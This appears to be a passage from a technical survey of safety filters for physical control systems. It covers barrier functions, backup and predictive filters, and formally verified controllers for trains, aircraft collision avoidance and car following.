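In the tunable version, ε grows with h, so the margin is large near danger and small elsewhere. Li and colleagues choose ε = ε₀e^(λh) and select the two constants by checking the limit at sample states, with an allowance for the gaps between those states. In a cruise-control simulation where the car ahead braked at 4 m/s², their filter stayed within its limits of 6 m/s² for braking and 0.8 m/s² for acceleration. An earlier hand-tuned version exceeded its limits.

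The numbers in this example do not support a guarantee for the whole safe set. Li and colleagues assume that h changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance between states, but h rises by one metre for every extra metre of headway. The method also requires every safe state to lie within 0.1 of a sample. With states measured in metres and metres per second, 2,000 balls of that radius would fill less than a thousandth of the safe set.

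### Hidden states that run away

Even with unlimited actuators, a valid barrier function protects only the quantity it describes. The chain for the car includes both d and v, so it covers the whole state. Other machines have states outside the chain, and the filter can drive those states to extreme values while protecting h.

Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with a system of three states:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u, x₃′ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

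The constraint is x₁ ≥ 0, and x₃ is the hidden state. Without a filter, a standard controller brings the system to its target for both a = −1 and a = 1. Choi and colleagues then add an exponential barrier filter with gains of 2 and 3.

The filter hardly changes the outcome when a = −1, but when a = 1, x₃ grows without limit even though x₁ stays nonnegative. The filter keeps x₂ at or above −2x₁, so 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative. Once x₃ is positive, it therefore grows at a rate of at least x₃ and doubles at least every 0.7 seconds. In this run, the original controller alone would have kept x₁ nonnegative and the system stable. The filter made the system diverge by intervening when x₁ fell faster than the barrier condition allows.

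A more familiar example is a pole balanced on a cart. The filter can keep the pole within 60° of upright by pushing the cart, but in Choi and colleagues' simulation the cart then drifted away.

Classical control theory calls systems without this problem minimum phase, meaning that their hidden states settle down when the controller holds the output at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt the idea to barrier functions, where the filter keeps h nonnegative instead of holding it at zero. They require that some nonnegative signal can make the hidden states settle. For linear systems with one input, this is possible only if the hidden states settle by themselves, which is why a = −1 works and a = 1 does not.

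If the condition holds, the hidden states settle strongly enough, and the gains are large enough, some controller can satisfy the barrier condition and keep every state bounded. An ordinary filter may still fail because it does not search for that controller. In the cart example, even a controller designed to keep every state bounded let the cart drift when the gains were 2, but not when they were 10. Keeping the hidden states bounded may therefore require high gains, which limited actuators can rule out. In the running example, the car's brakes rule out a first gain above 0.4 at 20 m/s. A second input can help. In the three-state example with a = 1, adding one that acts directly on x₃ kept every state bounded.

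### Deadlock

A filter can also stop a machine from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot can move in any direction and is always commanded to head straight for a goal on the far side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall and keeps the rest, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it, and the robot stays there forever without violating the constraint.

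Control engineers call such a point an unwanted equilibrium, and the situation a deadlock. How easily the robot gets stuck depends on the obstacle's shape. At a round pillar, it gets stuck only if it approaches exactly head-on, because any offset leaves a sideways component that carries it round. But every approach that meets the wall can end at the same point. The quadratic program can't solve this, because at each moment it only computes the safe command closest to the original one. Finding the end of the wall requires a planner that looks further ahead.

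### Linear controllers that are safe and stable

A filter makes even a linear controller nonlinear, so it is hard to predict where the system will end up. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (Mestres, Mousavi et al., 2026) cites studies of filters that caused unwanted equilibria, endless cycles and unbounded motion. The paper avoids the filter and examines when a linear controller, u = −Kx, can satisfy all the barrier conditions and still bring a linear system to its target from every starting state, which rules out deadlock.

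For limits that are linear in the state, with linear chains, they prove that one exists if and only if three conditions hold. The target must satisfy all the limits. If several limits need the same combination of inputs, their barrier conditions must be compatible. The inputs that remain after satisfying the limits must also be able to stabilise the hidden states.

The proof depends on a simple fact, that a linear expression can be nonnegative in every state only if it is constant. This fixes the controller's response in every input direction that affects a limit. In the case of the car, suppose the target is to park 10 metres from the wall. The only linear controller that qualifies is

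u = γ₁γ₂(d − 10) − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

The car has only one input, and the wall constraint leaves no freedom in choosing it. Because the car has no hidden states, this controller brings it to the target.

Mestres and colleagues apply the theorem to an aircraft whose roll rate must stay within 0.4 radians per second, about 23 degrees per second. The aircraft has two inputs, ailerons and rudder. Both limits on the roll rate constrain the same combination of these inputs, which leaves another combination free for stability and performance. One of their designs guarantees stability with up to 11 degrees of extra phase lag in the control loop, and in simulation the margin reached 60 degrees.

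The theorem's conditions are exact only for linear controllers that satisfy the barrier conditions in every state, including states outside the safe set. When the theorem's conditions fail, a nonlinear controller may still work, but Mestres and colleagues know of no general method for constructing one. The theorem also places no limit on the inputs. With both gains at 0.4, the parking controller would command a stationary car one kilometre from the wall to accelerate at 158 m/s².

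## Guarantees from a fallback manoeuvre

A designer can guarantee safety without knowing the viability kernel if the machine has a fallback manoeuvre that reliably ends somewhere safe. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking. A computer simulates it from the current state, and if the simulated car stops before the wall, the current state is recoverable. The simulation replaces the formula d ≥ v²/16, so the method also works for machines that have no such formula. Auto GCAS, which is already in service, uses a fallback manoeuvre in this way to pull fighter jets away from the ground.

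### Growing a safe set from a small one

The method needs a backup set, which is a small set of states inside the constraint set, and a backup controller, which is a fixed rule that stays within the actuators' limits and keeps the machine in the backup set once it is there. For the car, the backup set contains the states in which it is stopped short of the wall. The backup controller applies full braking, which also holds the car still once it has stopped.

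Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the machine reaches from x after τ seconds under the backup controller. As before, h is nonnegative on the constraint set, and h_b is nonnegative on the backup set. For a horizon of T seconds, the certified set is

C = {x : h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0}.

The set C is controlled invariant, because the backup controller keeps the machine inside it. Suppose the machine starts at a state x in C and follows the backup controller for s seconds. If it keeps following that controller, it continues along the path simulated from x, which satisfies the constraint up to time T and is in the backup set from time T onwards. The next T seconds therefore also satisfy the constraint and end in the backup set, so the new state is in C too. Actuator limits need no separate check, because the backup controller never exceeds them.

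For the car, C contains the states with d ≥ v²/16 and v ≤ 8T. With a horizon of T = 2 seconds, C therefore contains no states above 16 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall, because the simulation ends before the car has stopped.

### Conditions on the command

The simplest filter simulates the fallback from the state the next command would lead to. If the simulation succeeds, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller. Schoellig and colleagues call this model predictive shielding. The braking filter in the first section works this way, and its interventions are abrupt.

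Backup barrier functions intervene more gradually, by applying the barrier condition to every point on the simulated path. In the form that van Wijk and colleagues give, the command u must satisfy

∇h(φ(τ, x)) Φ(τ, x) (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(φ(τ, x))) for all τ from 0 to T,

and a similar condition with h_b at the end of the path. The matrix Φ(τ, x) describes how a small change in the current state would move the point that the path reaches τ seconds later. The computer calculates it along with the path. Each condition is then linear in u, so the filter is again a quadratic program.

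The simulated distance of the braking car is d − vτ + 4τ² until it stops, and the condition becomes

v + uτ ≤ α(d − vτ + 4τ²).

Under full braking, the left side is the simulated speed at time τ. On any braking path that ends before the wall, this speed is at most four times the square root of the remaining distance. Full braking therefore satisfies every condition if α(r) = 4√r. The simpler choice α(r) = r does not work. At 8 m/s and 4 metres from the wall, the car can just stop, but the condition for τ = 0 is 8 ≤ 4, which no command can satisfy. The theorem behind the method guarantees only that suitable functions exist, so the designer has to check that the chosen function is suitable.

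Each instant between 0 and T also has its own condition, and a computer can check only finitely many. Van Wijk and colleagues assume that if the conditions hold at instants spaced closely enough, they also hold in between. A designer can replace this assumption with a margin. If h changes by at most L per second along the path and the checked instants are Δ seconds apart, requiring h ≥ LΔ/2 at each one keeps h nonnegative between them. For the car at 20 m/s, checked every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 1 metre.

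### Better fallbacks certify larger sets

In the standard method, one controller has to bring the machine to the backup set and keep it there. To prove that it keeps the machine there, designers usually choose gains low enough that the actuators never reach their limits inside the set. But low gains slow the return, so fewer states pass the simulation.

Van Wijk and colleagues use one controller to return the machine to the backup set and another, the backup controller, to keep it there. The first can be any controller, however aggressive, and a smooth switch hands over to the backup controller by the time the machine reaches the set. The combination is itself a valid backup controller, so the proof above still applies.

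The test used a mass between two walls, with an acceleration limit of 1, a horizon of 2 seconds and a small ellipse around the centre as the backup set. The first fallback was the backup controller alone. The second used gains 30 times higher, cut off at the acceleration limit, and the third approximated the fastest possible return to the centre. Both aggressive fallbacks gave significantly larger certified sets than the first.

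Even the fastest return to the centre can leave out recoverable states. On the 50-metre track, with an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², a mass at rest beside a wall is recoverable, but it needs 3.5 seconds to reach the centre and stop. A 2-second horizon would exclude it. A larger backup set helps more than a faster return. If the backup set contains every state of rest between the walls and the fallback is to brake, a horizon of 3.6 seconds certifies the whole viability kernel. (The smooth theory needs a backup set with some width, so in practice the set would also include very slow motion with room to stop.)

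In a second simulation, a quadrotor had to land in a narrow space between walls, with limits on its thrust and turning moment. Its backup set was a small region around a hover point. The standard filter kept the quadrotor safe but stopped it well short of the landing spot, because every simulated path had to return to the hover region in time. With a separate return controller, the quadrotor got much closer but still did not reach the landing spot.

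It reached the landing spot only when the filter also adjusted the return controller's gains in flight to move the end of the simulated path deeper into the backup set. The adjustment does not weaken the guarantee, because the filter can always keep the current gains.

### Predictive safety filters

A fixed fallback excludes every state from which only some other manoeuvre would work. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let the filter search for a manoeuvre instead. At each step, it plans N commands u₀, …, u_(N−1) and solves

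minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖ subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with x_N in S.

Here x₀ is the current state, and every planned state and command must stay within its limits. S is the terminal set, a known set of safe states with its own controller. The filter applies u₀ and looks for a new plan at the next step. If it finds one, it discards the rest of the old plan; otherwise, it continues with the old plan.

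Suppose the filter plans six half-second steps for the car, with rest short of the wall as the terminal set, and a learned controller keeps requesting a constant 20 m/s. Holding that speed for one step and then braking fully takes 10 + 25 = 35 metres, so the filter passes the command when the car is 36 metres from the wall. After that step the car is 26 metres away, too close to hold its speed for another step. The filter instead brakes at 7.1 m/s², the closest command that still allows the car to stop in time. It then brakes fully, and the car stops at the wall.

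### Why a feasible plan stays feasible

Suppose a plan exists now and leads through the states x₁, …, x_N. The machine applies u₀ and arrives at x₁. At the next step, the filter can use the plan

u₁, u₂, …, u_(N−1), κ(x_N),

where κ is the terminal set's controller. All but the last command follow the rest of the old plan, which the filter has already checked. The last command keeps the machine in the terminal set. So a plan exists at the next step, and by the same argument at every later step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

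The argument requires κ to keep the machine inside S, but Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that κ keep it inside the constraint set. Their example is a pendulum that may swing between −60° and 185°, where 0° is hanging straight down. The terminal set contains angles within 30° of hanging and speeds of at most 30° per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still moving outwards leaves this set before it swings back, although it violates no constraint.

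There may then be no full-length plan at the next step, but the last N − 1 commands of the old plan still work. The filter shortens the horizon by one step each time it fails to find a full-length plan. If it fails N times in a row, the machine has reached the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. This also works when a full-length plan exists but the solver doesn't find it.

### What breaks the argument

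The argument fails under model error because the machine no longer arrives exactly at x₁, and the rest of the old plan may not work from the state it reaches. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations can make the filter fail.

The 2018 filter guards against this by tightening the limits along the plan. At step i they shrink by the fraction

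εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − √ρ).

The constant ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is smaller the faster a controller can bring the machine back to its planned path. A state that was i + 1 steps ahead in the old plan is i steps ahead in the new one, where the limits are looser. The difference leaves room for the error.

With the pendulum's values, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, this margin shrinks the limits by 38 per cent over a 20-step plan and would leave no room in a 58-step plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every such margin, the filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. They set the pendulum's values by repeated simulation, so the proof does not guarantee safety with those values.

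The filter also restricts its plans to states where there is enough data for the model to be reliable. With the filter, a learning controller swung the simulated pendulum upright after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of data, without violating any limits. The controller did violate limits when it ran without the filter.

A faulty terminal set invalidates the argument even when the model is perfect. Suppose the designer counts any car slower than 5 m/s as safe. A plan could then end with the car half a metre from the wall at 4 m/s, although it needs a metre to stop from that speed. Lunardi and colleagues point out that numerically approximated terminal sets generally have this fault. A common response is to heavily penalise plans that end outside the terminal set instead of forbidding them, so that the solver always returns a plan, but Lunardi and colleagues note that this does not restore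 the guarantee.

*Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) builds its terminal set from a finite sample of models, so recursive feasibility holds only with a stated confidence. A smaller terminal set would guarantee it without this qualification, but from fewer states.

Relaxed limits can still help a machine recover. The 2021 filter solves a second problem that always has a solution and steers the machine back to states from which the original filter works. Its guarantee relies on tightened limits and a barrier function at the end of the plan. This method is useful for a limit that a machine can briefly exceed, such as a speed limit, but it cannot help a car that is already too close to the wall to stop.

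The surroundings can also change. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the stored plan may lead into them. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that both predictive and barrier filters depend on a safe set that is valid for the current environment.

### Fixed fallback or fresh plan

| | Backup barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|
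| Work at each step | One simulation and a quadratic program | A search over whole plans |
| States it can certify | Those from which one fixed fallback works | Those from which some plan works |
| Main requirements | A valid backup set, suitable α and closely spaced points | A valid terminal set and a solver that finds the first plan |

With the same horizon and final set, the predictive filter can certify every state that the backup filter can, because the fallback is one of its possible plans. For the car in front of the wall, the two certify the same states. On a wide road with a narrow obstacle, a backup filter that relies on full braking excludes states from which the car could not stop in time but could swerve. A predictive filter can find the swerve and certify these states.

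Searching for a plan takes computing time. For linear models with linear limits, the search is a quadratic program, but for most machines it is a nonconvex problem, and a solver may find a poor plan or none. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) notes that the time typically grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon makes the search take about eight times as long. With a fixed fallback, a longer horizon only lengthens the simulation. Designers will therefore often prefer the backup filter for a fast machine with a good fallback, and the predictive filter for a slow machine in cluttered surroundings.

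### Pooling several fallbacks

A backup filter can also use more than one fallback, since the union of their certified sets is still controlled invariant. But a quadratic program that imposes every fallback's conditions at once keeps the machine in the intersection of the sets, which is smaller than any of them.

Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, relax the conditions for the fallbacks that the machine does not currently need. For sets with barrier functions h₁, h₂ and so on, the filter requires

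ḣⱼ ≥ −α(hⱼ) − ωp(hⱼ − h_max).

Here h_max is the largest of the functions at the current state, and p is zero at zero and positive everywhere else. The quadratic program solves for ω ≥ 0 together with the command and penalizes large values of ω. The condition for the set with the largest margin stays unchanged, and a large enough ω relaxes the others. For backup sets, the same term relaxes the conditions along each simulated path.

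The method still requires the strict conditions to be compatible where sets overlap. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle head-on and can only just avoid it by swerving left or right. Both fallbacks have the same margin, but one requires steering left and the other steering right, so no single command satisfies both. The car is safe because it could swerve either way, but the quadratic program has no solution. Ong and colleagues assume that this does not happen. They also assume that finitely many points along each path are enough, which they call "practical safety".

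In one simulation, a satellite with weak actuators had to keep its heat shield within a fixed angle of a set direction to protect it from the Sun. The commanded path circled the edge of the permitted region and sometimes left it. With one backup set, the satellite stayed safe but could not get near the edge. With five, one at the centre and four around it, the satellite reached the edge without crossing it. In another simulation, a spacecraft near an asteroid could not approach its desired orbit with a single backup set.

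### Fallbacks from an uncertain state

The simulation has to start from the machine's estimate of its state, and the true state may follow a different path. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) surround the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. The whole tube must satisfy the constraint and end inside the backup set.

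The tube's width depends on how fast errors grow. If the initial error is at most δ, their general bound after τ seconds is

δe^((L_f + L_g ū)τ),

where L_f and L_g measure how strongly the machine's dynamics depend on its state and ū is the largest backup command. Suppose the car's position and speed may be wrong by 1 metre and 1 m/s. After 2.5 seconds of simulated braking, the true error in distance is at most 3.5 metres, but the general bound gives 17. A tighter bound for linear systems gives 4. For a strongly nonlinear machine with no better bound, the tube may soon be too wide for any state to pass.

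The states that pass may not form a controlled invariant set, so the quadratic program may at some point have no solution. The filter then switches to the backup controller. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that this keeps the true state safe if the estimation error has a known bound and the backup controller tolerates that error inside the backup set. The filter never had to switch in their simulations. The proof does not cover disturbances such as wind, which they treat in separate work that assumes a perfectly known state.

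### A long simulation instead of a backup set

For some machines, even a small backup set is hard to find. Policy-based barrier functions don't need one. They work like Breeden and Panagou's function in the previous section, but with any fixed controller, or policy, in place of the evasive manoeuvre. The barrier function V(x) is the lowest value h would take if the machine followed the policy forever from state x.

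Because a simulation cannot run forever, Knoedler and colleagues stop theirs after a fixed time. Their approximation is valid if the worst moment always comes before the simulation ends. When they simulated a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, for 5 seconds, their method marked some unsafe states as safe, and the filter failed. Simulating for 10 seconds marked almost the same set of states as safe as simulating for 30, which suggests that 10 was enough but does not prove it.

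The spacing of the simulated points also matters because the filter uses the slope of V to decide how hard to intervene. For the car under full braking, each extra metre per second of speed reduces the closest distance to the wall by v/8 metres, or 2.5 metres at 20 m/s. If the simulation has one point per second and lets the braking continue into reverse, the calculated reduction jumps from 2 to 3 metres as the speed passes 20 m/s. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the points, which eliminates the error in this case.

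One way to allow for disturbances is to simulate the policy under many random disturbances, including extreme ones, and use the worst result. This protects the machine only against the disturbances in the sample. In simulations of a one-fifth-scale racing car, the crash rate was 80 per cent with no filter, 12 per cent with a policy-based filter that ignored disturbances and 9 per cent with one that sampled them.

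They also flew a small quadcopter past an obstacle, using 64 simulated disturbances over 5 seconds. A laptop updated the filter 100 times a second. At one setting of α, the quadcopter collided on every flight with the filter that ignored model errors and on none with the filter that sampled them. The filter that ignored errors also avoided collisions when α was small enough, but the right value is hard to know before flying.

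## Machine-checked proofs for trains, cars and aircraft

A proof checker is a program that can catch errors like the one behind the faulty guarantee for noisy systems. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules, so the proof must state every case and assumption. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) notes that many of the techniques it uses had predecessors that turned out to be unsound, meaning they could "prove" false statements.

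A checked proof can also be more general than any set of tests. A simulation has to be run with a specific braking rate, but a proof can use a symbol b for the rate and hold for every positive value of b.

Engineers often use KeYmaera X to produce machine-checked proofs about moving machines. It is a prover for systems that combine continuous motion with decisions by a computer. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that the code that must be correct for its proofs to be valid is less than 2,000 lines long. However, KeYmaera X passes pure arithmetic problems to Mathematica or Z3, so users have to trust those programs too.

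### The running car as a program

KeYmaera X works in differential dynamic logic, which describes a machine as a short program. Suppose the car's controller gets to act at least once every ε seconds. Each time, it either brakes fully or, if a test Q succeeds, picks any acceleration between −b and A. Then the car moves:

((?Q; u := ∗; ?(−b ≤ u ≤ A)) ∪ u := −b); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = u, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

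A question mark is a test, ∪ is a free choice between two options, and u := ∗ sets u to any value at all. The part after & says that the car does not roll backwards and that at most ε seconds pass before the controller acts again. If α is this whole program, α* repeats it any number of times, and [α*]P means that P is true after every possible run. The safety claim, for positive b, A and ε and a speed that starts nonnegative, is

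v² ≤ 2bd → [α*] d ≥ 0.

To prove a claim about endless repetition, the prover needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through each round and implies the claim. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, the condition for a state to be recoverable. It implies d ≥ 0 because v² is never negative. Under full braking, the rate of change of 2bd − v² is zero, so the invariant stays true, as in Nagumo's test, and the prover doesn't have to solve the equations of motion.

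The other option determines Q. In the worst case, the car accelerates at A for the full ε seconds and only then starts to brake. The invariant survives if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, derived this condition for trains and proved that no smaller distance is enough. If the example car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and its controller acts ten times a second, then when travelling at 20 m/s it may accelerate only if it is at least 27.8 metres from the wall. If the controller acts once a second, the required distance is 54.6 metres. Since the program leaves the choice of u open, the test Q can serve as a safety filter for any controller, learned or not.

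### European train control

At the most advanced level of the European Train Control System, a control centre radios each train a movement authority, which is a point on the track that the train must not pass, or must not pass above a given speed. Platzer and Quesel translated the official specification's informal description into a hybrid program in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. The model was unsafe because the specification omitted the conditions that its adjustable values must meet.

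One missing condition was the distance at which a train has to start braking, given by the formula above. Another concerned changes to the authority. If the old authority ends at position e₀ with speed limit v₀, and the new one ends at e₁ with limit v₁, the change is safe when

v₀² − v₁² ≤ 2b(e₁ − e₀).

If the train has to stop at the end of both the old and the new movement authority, the control centre may move the end further away but never closer. The centre does not reliably know where the train is, and the train may already need all the remaining distance to stop.

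Platzer and Quesel proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so every violation leads to a counterexample. For changes to the authority, this result assumes that radio messages can get lost. They also proved that a train can still reach any point on the track if the centre keeps extending its authority, so the conditions don't ensure safety merely by keeping every train parked.

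Another version allows for a disturbance of up to w by replacing b with b − w and A with A + w. With a disturbance of up to 2 m/s², the car in the running example, travelling at 20 m/s, may accelerate only if it is at least 37 metres away, instead of 27.8. The computer completed the main safety proof in about four minutes without human help. The proof for a more realistic speed controller needed 16 human interventions.

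These proofs show that each train stays within its authority. To conclude that trains never collide, one also has to assume that the centre never grants two trains the same stretch of track.

### Freight trains on hills

A freight train's air brakes take time to reach full force, and on a downhill slope the train's weight pulls it forward. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) proved a controller safe for the US regulator's model of train motion. Each earlier proof had left out at least two of these factors: slope, track curvature, rolling and air resistance, and air-brake delay.

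Kabra and colleagues' simplest controller reuses the condition from the running car example, with the steepest slope on the railway as the disturbance. It is safe but brakes much too early, so they refined it in stages and proved each version safe. They could not use the exact stopping distance, because air resistance brings the tangent function into the solution and no algorithm can decide every statement that contains such functions. Instead, they used polynomials that provably never underestimate the distance. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) addresses this obstacle with axioms for approximate reasoning about functions defined by differential equations.

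They then compared their controller with an existing braking algorithm, which estimates the stopping distance by simulating the train in small time steps. In the simulated test, a loaded train of about 11,000 tons ran through a dip at 60 mph. For 19 of 400 possible end points, the existing algorithm's estimate was too short. At one of these points, the results were:

| Controller | Where the train stopped |
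|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its safety offset | 2,021 feet (616 m) short of the end |
| Existing algorithm without the offset | 9 feet (3 m) past the end |
| Proved controller | 332 feet (101 m) short of the end |

The regulator's target is to stop no more than 1,000 feet short. The offset prevents the overshoot here but misses this target by a wide margin. Kabra and colleagues point out that the step-by-step method's errors depend on the terrain and the step size, so they can construct an unsafe scenario for any fixed setting.

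The proof also showed that the existing algorithms all assume the locomotive is strong enough to hold the train on the steepest slope. When Kabra and colleagues simulated a standing train with too weak a locomotive on a 3 per cent slope, it rolled downhill until its air brakes took hold. If the train's movement authority ends within that distance, the train is in an unrecoverable state even while standing still.

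### Aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. It advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, based on a huge precomputed table of scores. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

An aircraft can't change its vertical speed instantly either. Suppose a pilot in level flight receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, the minimum the designers assume. The aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, which the designers also allow for, the aircraft has gained 100 feet only 10.6 seconds after the advice.

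The table was too large to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead defined a region of states for each kind of advice and proved that following the advice from any state in that region prevents a near-collision. They then checked the table against these regions at up to 648 billion states. They counted a state as a counterexample if it lay outside the region for the table's advice but inside the region for some other advice.

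In one counterexample, an aircraft using ACAS X was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another aircraft was 4,000 feet away and closing at 200 feet per second. It was 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both had carried on, they would have passed about 560 feet apart vertically. ACAS X advised the pilot of the first aircraft not to climb. Following that advice by levelling off at a quarter of g would have reduced the gap to about 30 feet. The ACAS X team had found the same fault by simulation and was already correcting it.

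There were about 15 billion counterexamples of this kind, but that number overstates the danger because ACAS X deliberately begins with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved larger regions that allow for one later correction, which left between 32 and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how pilots were assumed to respond. In one of them, both aircraft were descending and ACAS X advised the pilot to keep descending. An immediate climb would have prevented a near-collision, but two seconds after the pilot began to comply, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent that ACAS X could advise would prevent it.

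Even these states are not all dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Finding no counterexamples would not have proved the table safe either, because the comparison did not cover how ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries, and the system's sensors are imperfect.

The proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game. In one version, the other pilot may accelerate up or down at any rate up to c and change that rate at any time. The pilot with ACAS X has to commit to an acceleration first, because the system tracks the other aircraft's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

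The winning strategy is to accelerate by c more than before, so that the two aircraft still separate at least as fast as the original proof requires. The safe region stays the same, but this pilot's aircraft must be capable of the extra acceleration. If the other pilot can use a quarter of g, this pilot needs half of g. Cleaveland and colleagues note that no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

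### A safe distance behind another car

An automated car shares the road with drivers whom no control centre directs. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that test driving alone can't establish safety, because it would take about 30 billion miles to support a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

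The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most A during ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The safe distance is

v_rρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the running car's condition for accelerating, rearranged and with ρ in place of ε. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it brakes.

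Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, A = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car may need 47 metres to stop and the front car at least 25, so the safe distance is 22 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car can hit it at nearly 8 m/s even though it kept the safe distance. A larger b_max makes this less likely but requires larger gaps between cars. With no limit on b_max, the rear car would have to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, and stay 47 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values.

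When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ by braking at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car covers these episodes one after another. Each surrounding car imposes only an upper limit on acceleration, so the car can obey all the limits by obeying the strictest. This avoids the earlier conflict between the wall and the lorry, because RSS does not require the car to make room for the lorry. The lorry was only 10 metres behind, when it should have been 25 metres behind even with instant reactions.

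Critics object that such a rule settles who is to blame for a collision without ruling out the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that some collisions remain possible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it and could avoid that risk only by staying parked. They add that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held. A car's inability to control its neighbours is a good reason to settle for a weaker guarantee, but passengers should know that, on a road shared with careless drivers, RSS guarantees only that their own car will not cause a collision.

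The original paper gives its proofs in ordinary mathematics. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out logical foundations for RSS and describes its purpose as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X and proves it safe and optimal for motion along the lane. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It leaves out the equations of motion, so it can derive what the rules require of a driver but not whether the car can brake hard enough to comply.

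### Checking the model while the machine runs

A proved controller still has to be turned into software, and the real machine has to behave like the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* compiles its model to Python while preserving the safety proof. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023) describes a similar method for the freight-train controller, in which a railway enters its own values and a verified chain of tools generates the code.

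The second step needs measurements. ModelPlex, a method that works with KeYmaera X, turns a proved model into a run-time monitor. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains the principle and extends it to machines whose sensors measure only part of the state. The monitor compares two successive states and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. If one does, the safety proof still applies. Otherwise, the machine switches to a fallback such as full braking.

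For the running car, one part of the monitor checks each command. It accepts full braking at any time, and any other command between −b and A only if the distance passes the test Q. Another part checks the motion. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, its speed should be 19.2 m/s after a tenth of a second. A reading of 19.4 would mean the brakes are delivering only 6 m/s², and the proof no longer applies. No real car matches this calculation exactly, so a useful model has to allow a range of disturbances. Otherwise the monitor would raise the alarm all the time.

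In the freight-train test, a monitor of the first kind flagged the existing algorithm's decision in the run that ended 9 feet too far. Braking at that moment would have kept the train within its authority. A monitor of the motion may warn too late. If the car starts to brake exactly 25 metres from the wall and can decelerate at only 6 m/s² on that road, the monitor detects this within a tenth of a second, but the car is already braking as hard as it can and hits the wall at 10 m/s.

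## Safe sets computed numerically

The proofs for trains and cars start from a formula for the stopping distance, or from a polynomial that bounds it. When a machine has neither, a computer can work backwards from the failure states to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which solves the safety game between the controller and the disturbance.

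### The value function

Let h(x) be the signed distance from state x to failure, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car in front of the wall, h is simply d. The value function V(τ, x) is the outcome of the game over the next τ seconds, meaning the lowest h that the machine reaches if both sides play optimally:

V(τ, x) = max_u min_w min_(0≤s≤τ) h(x(s)).

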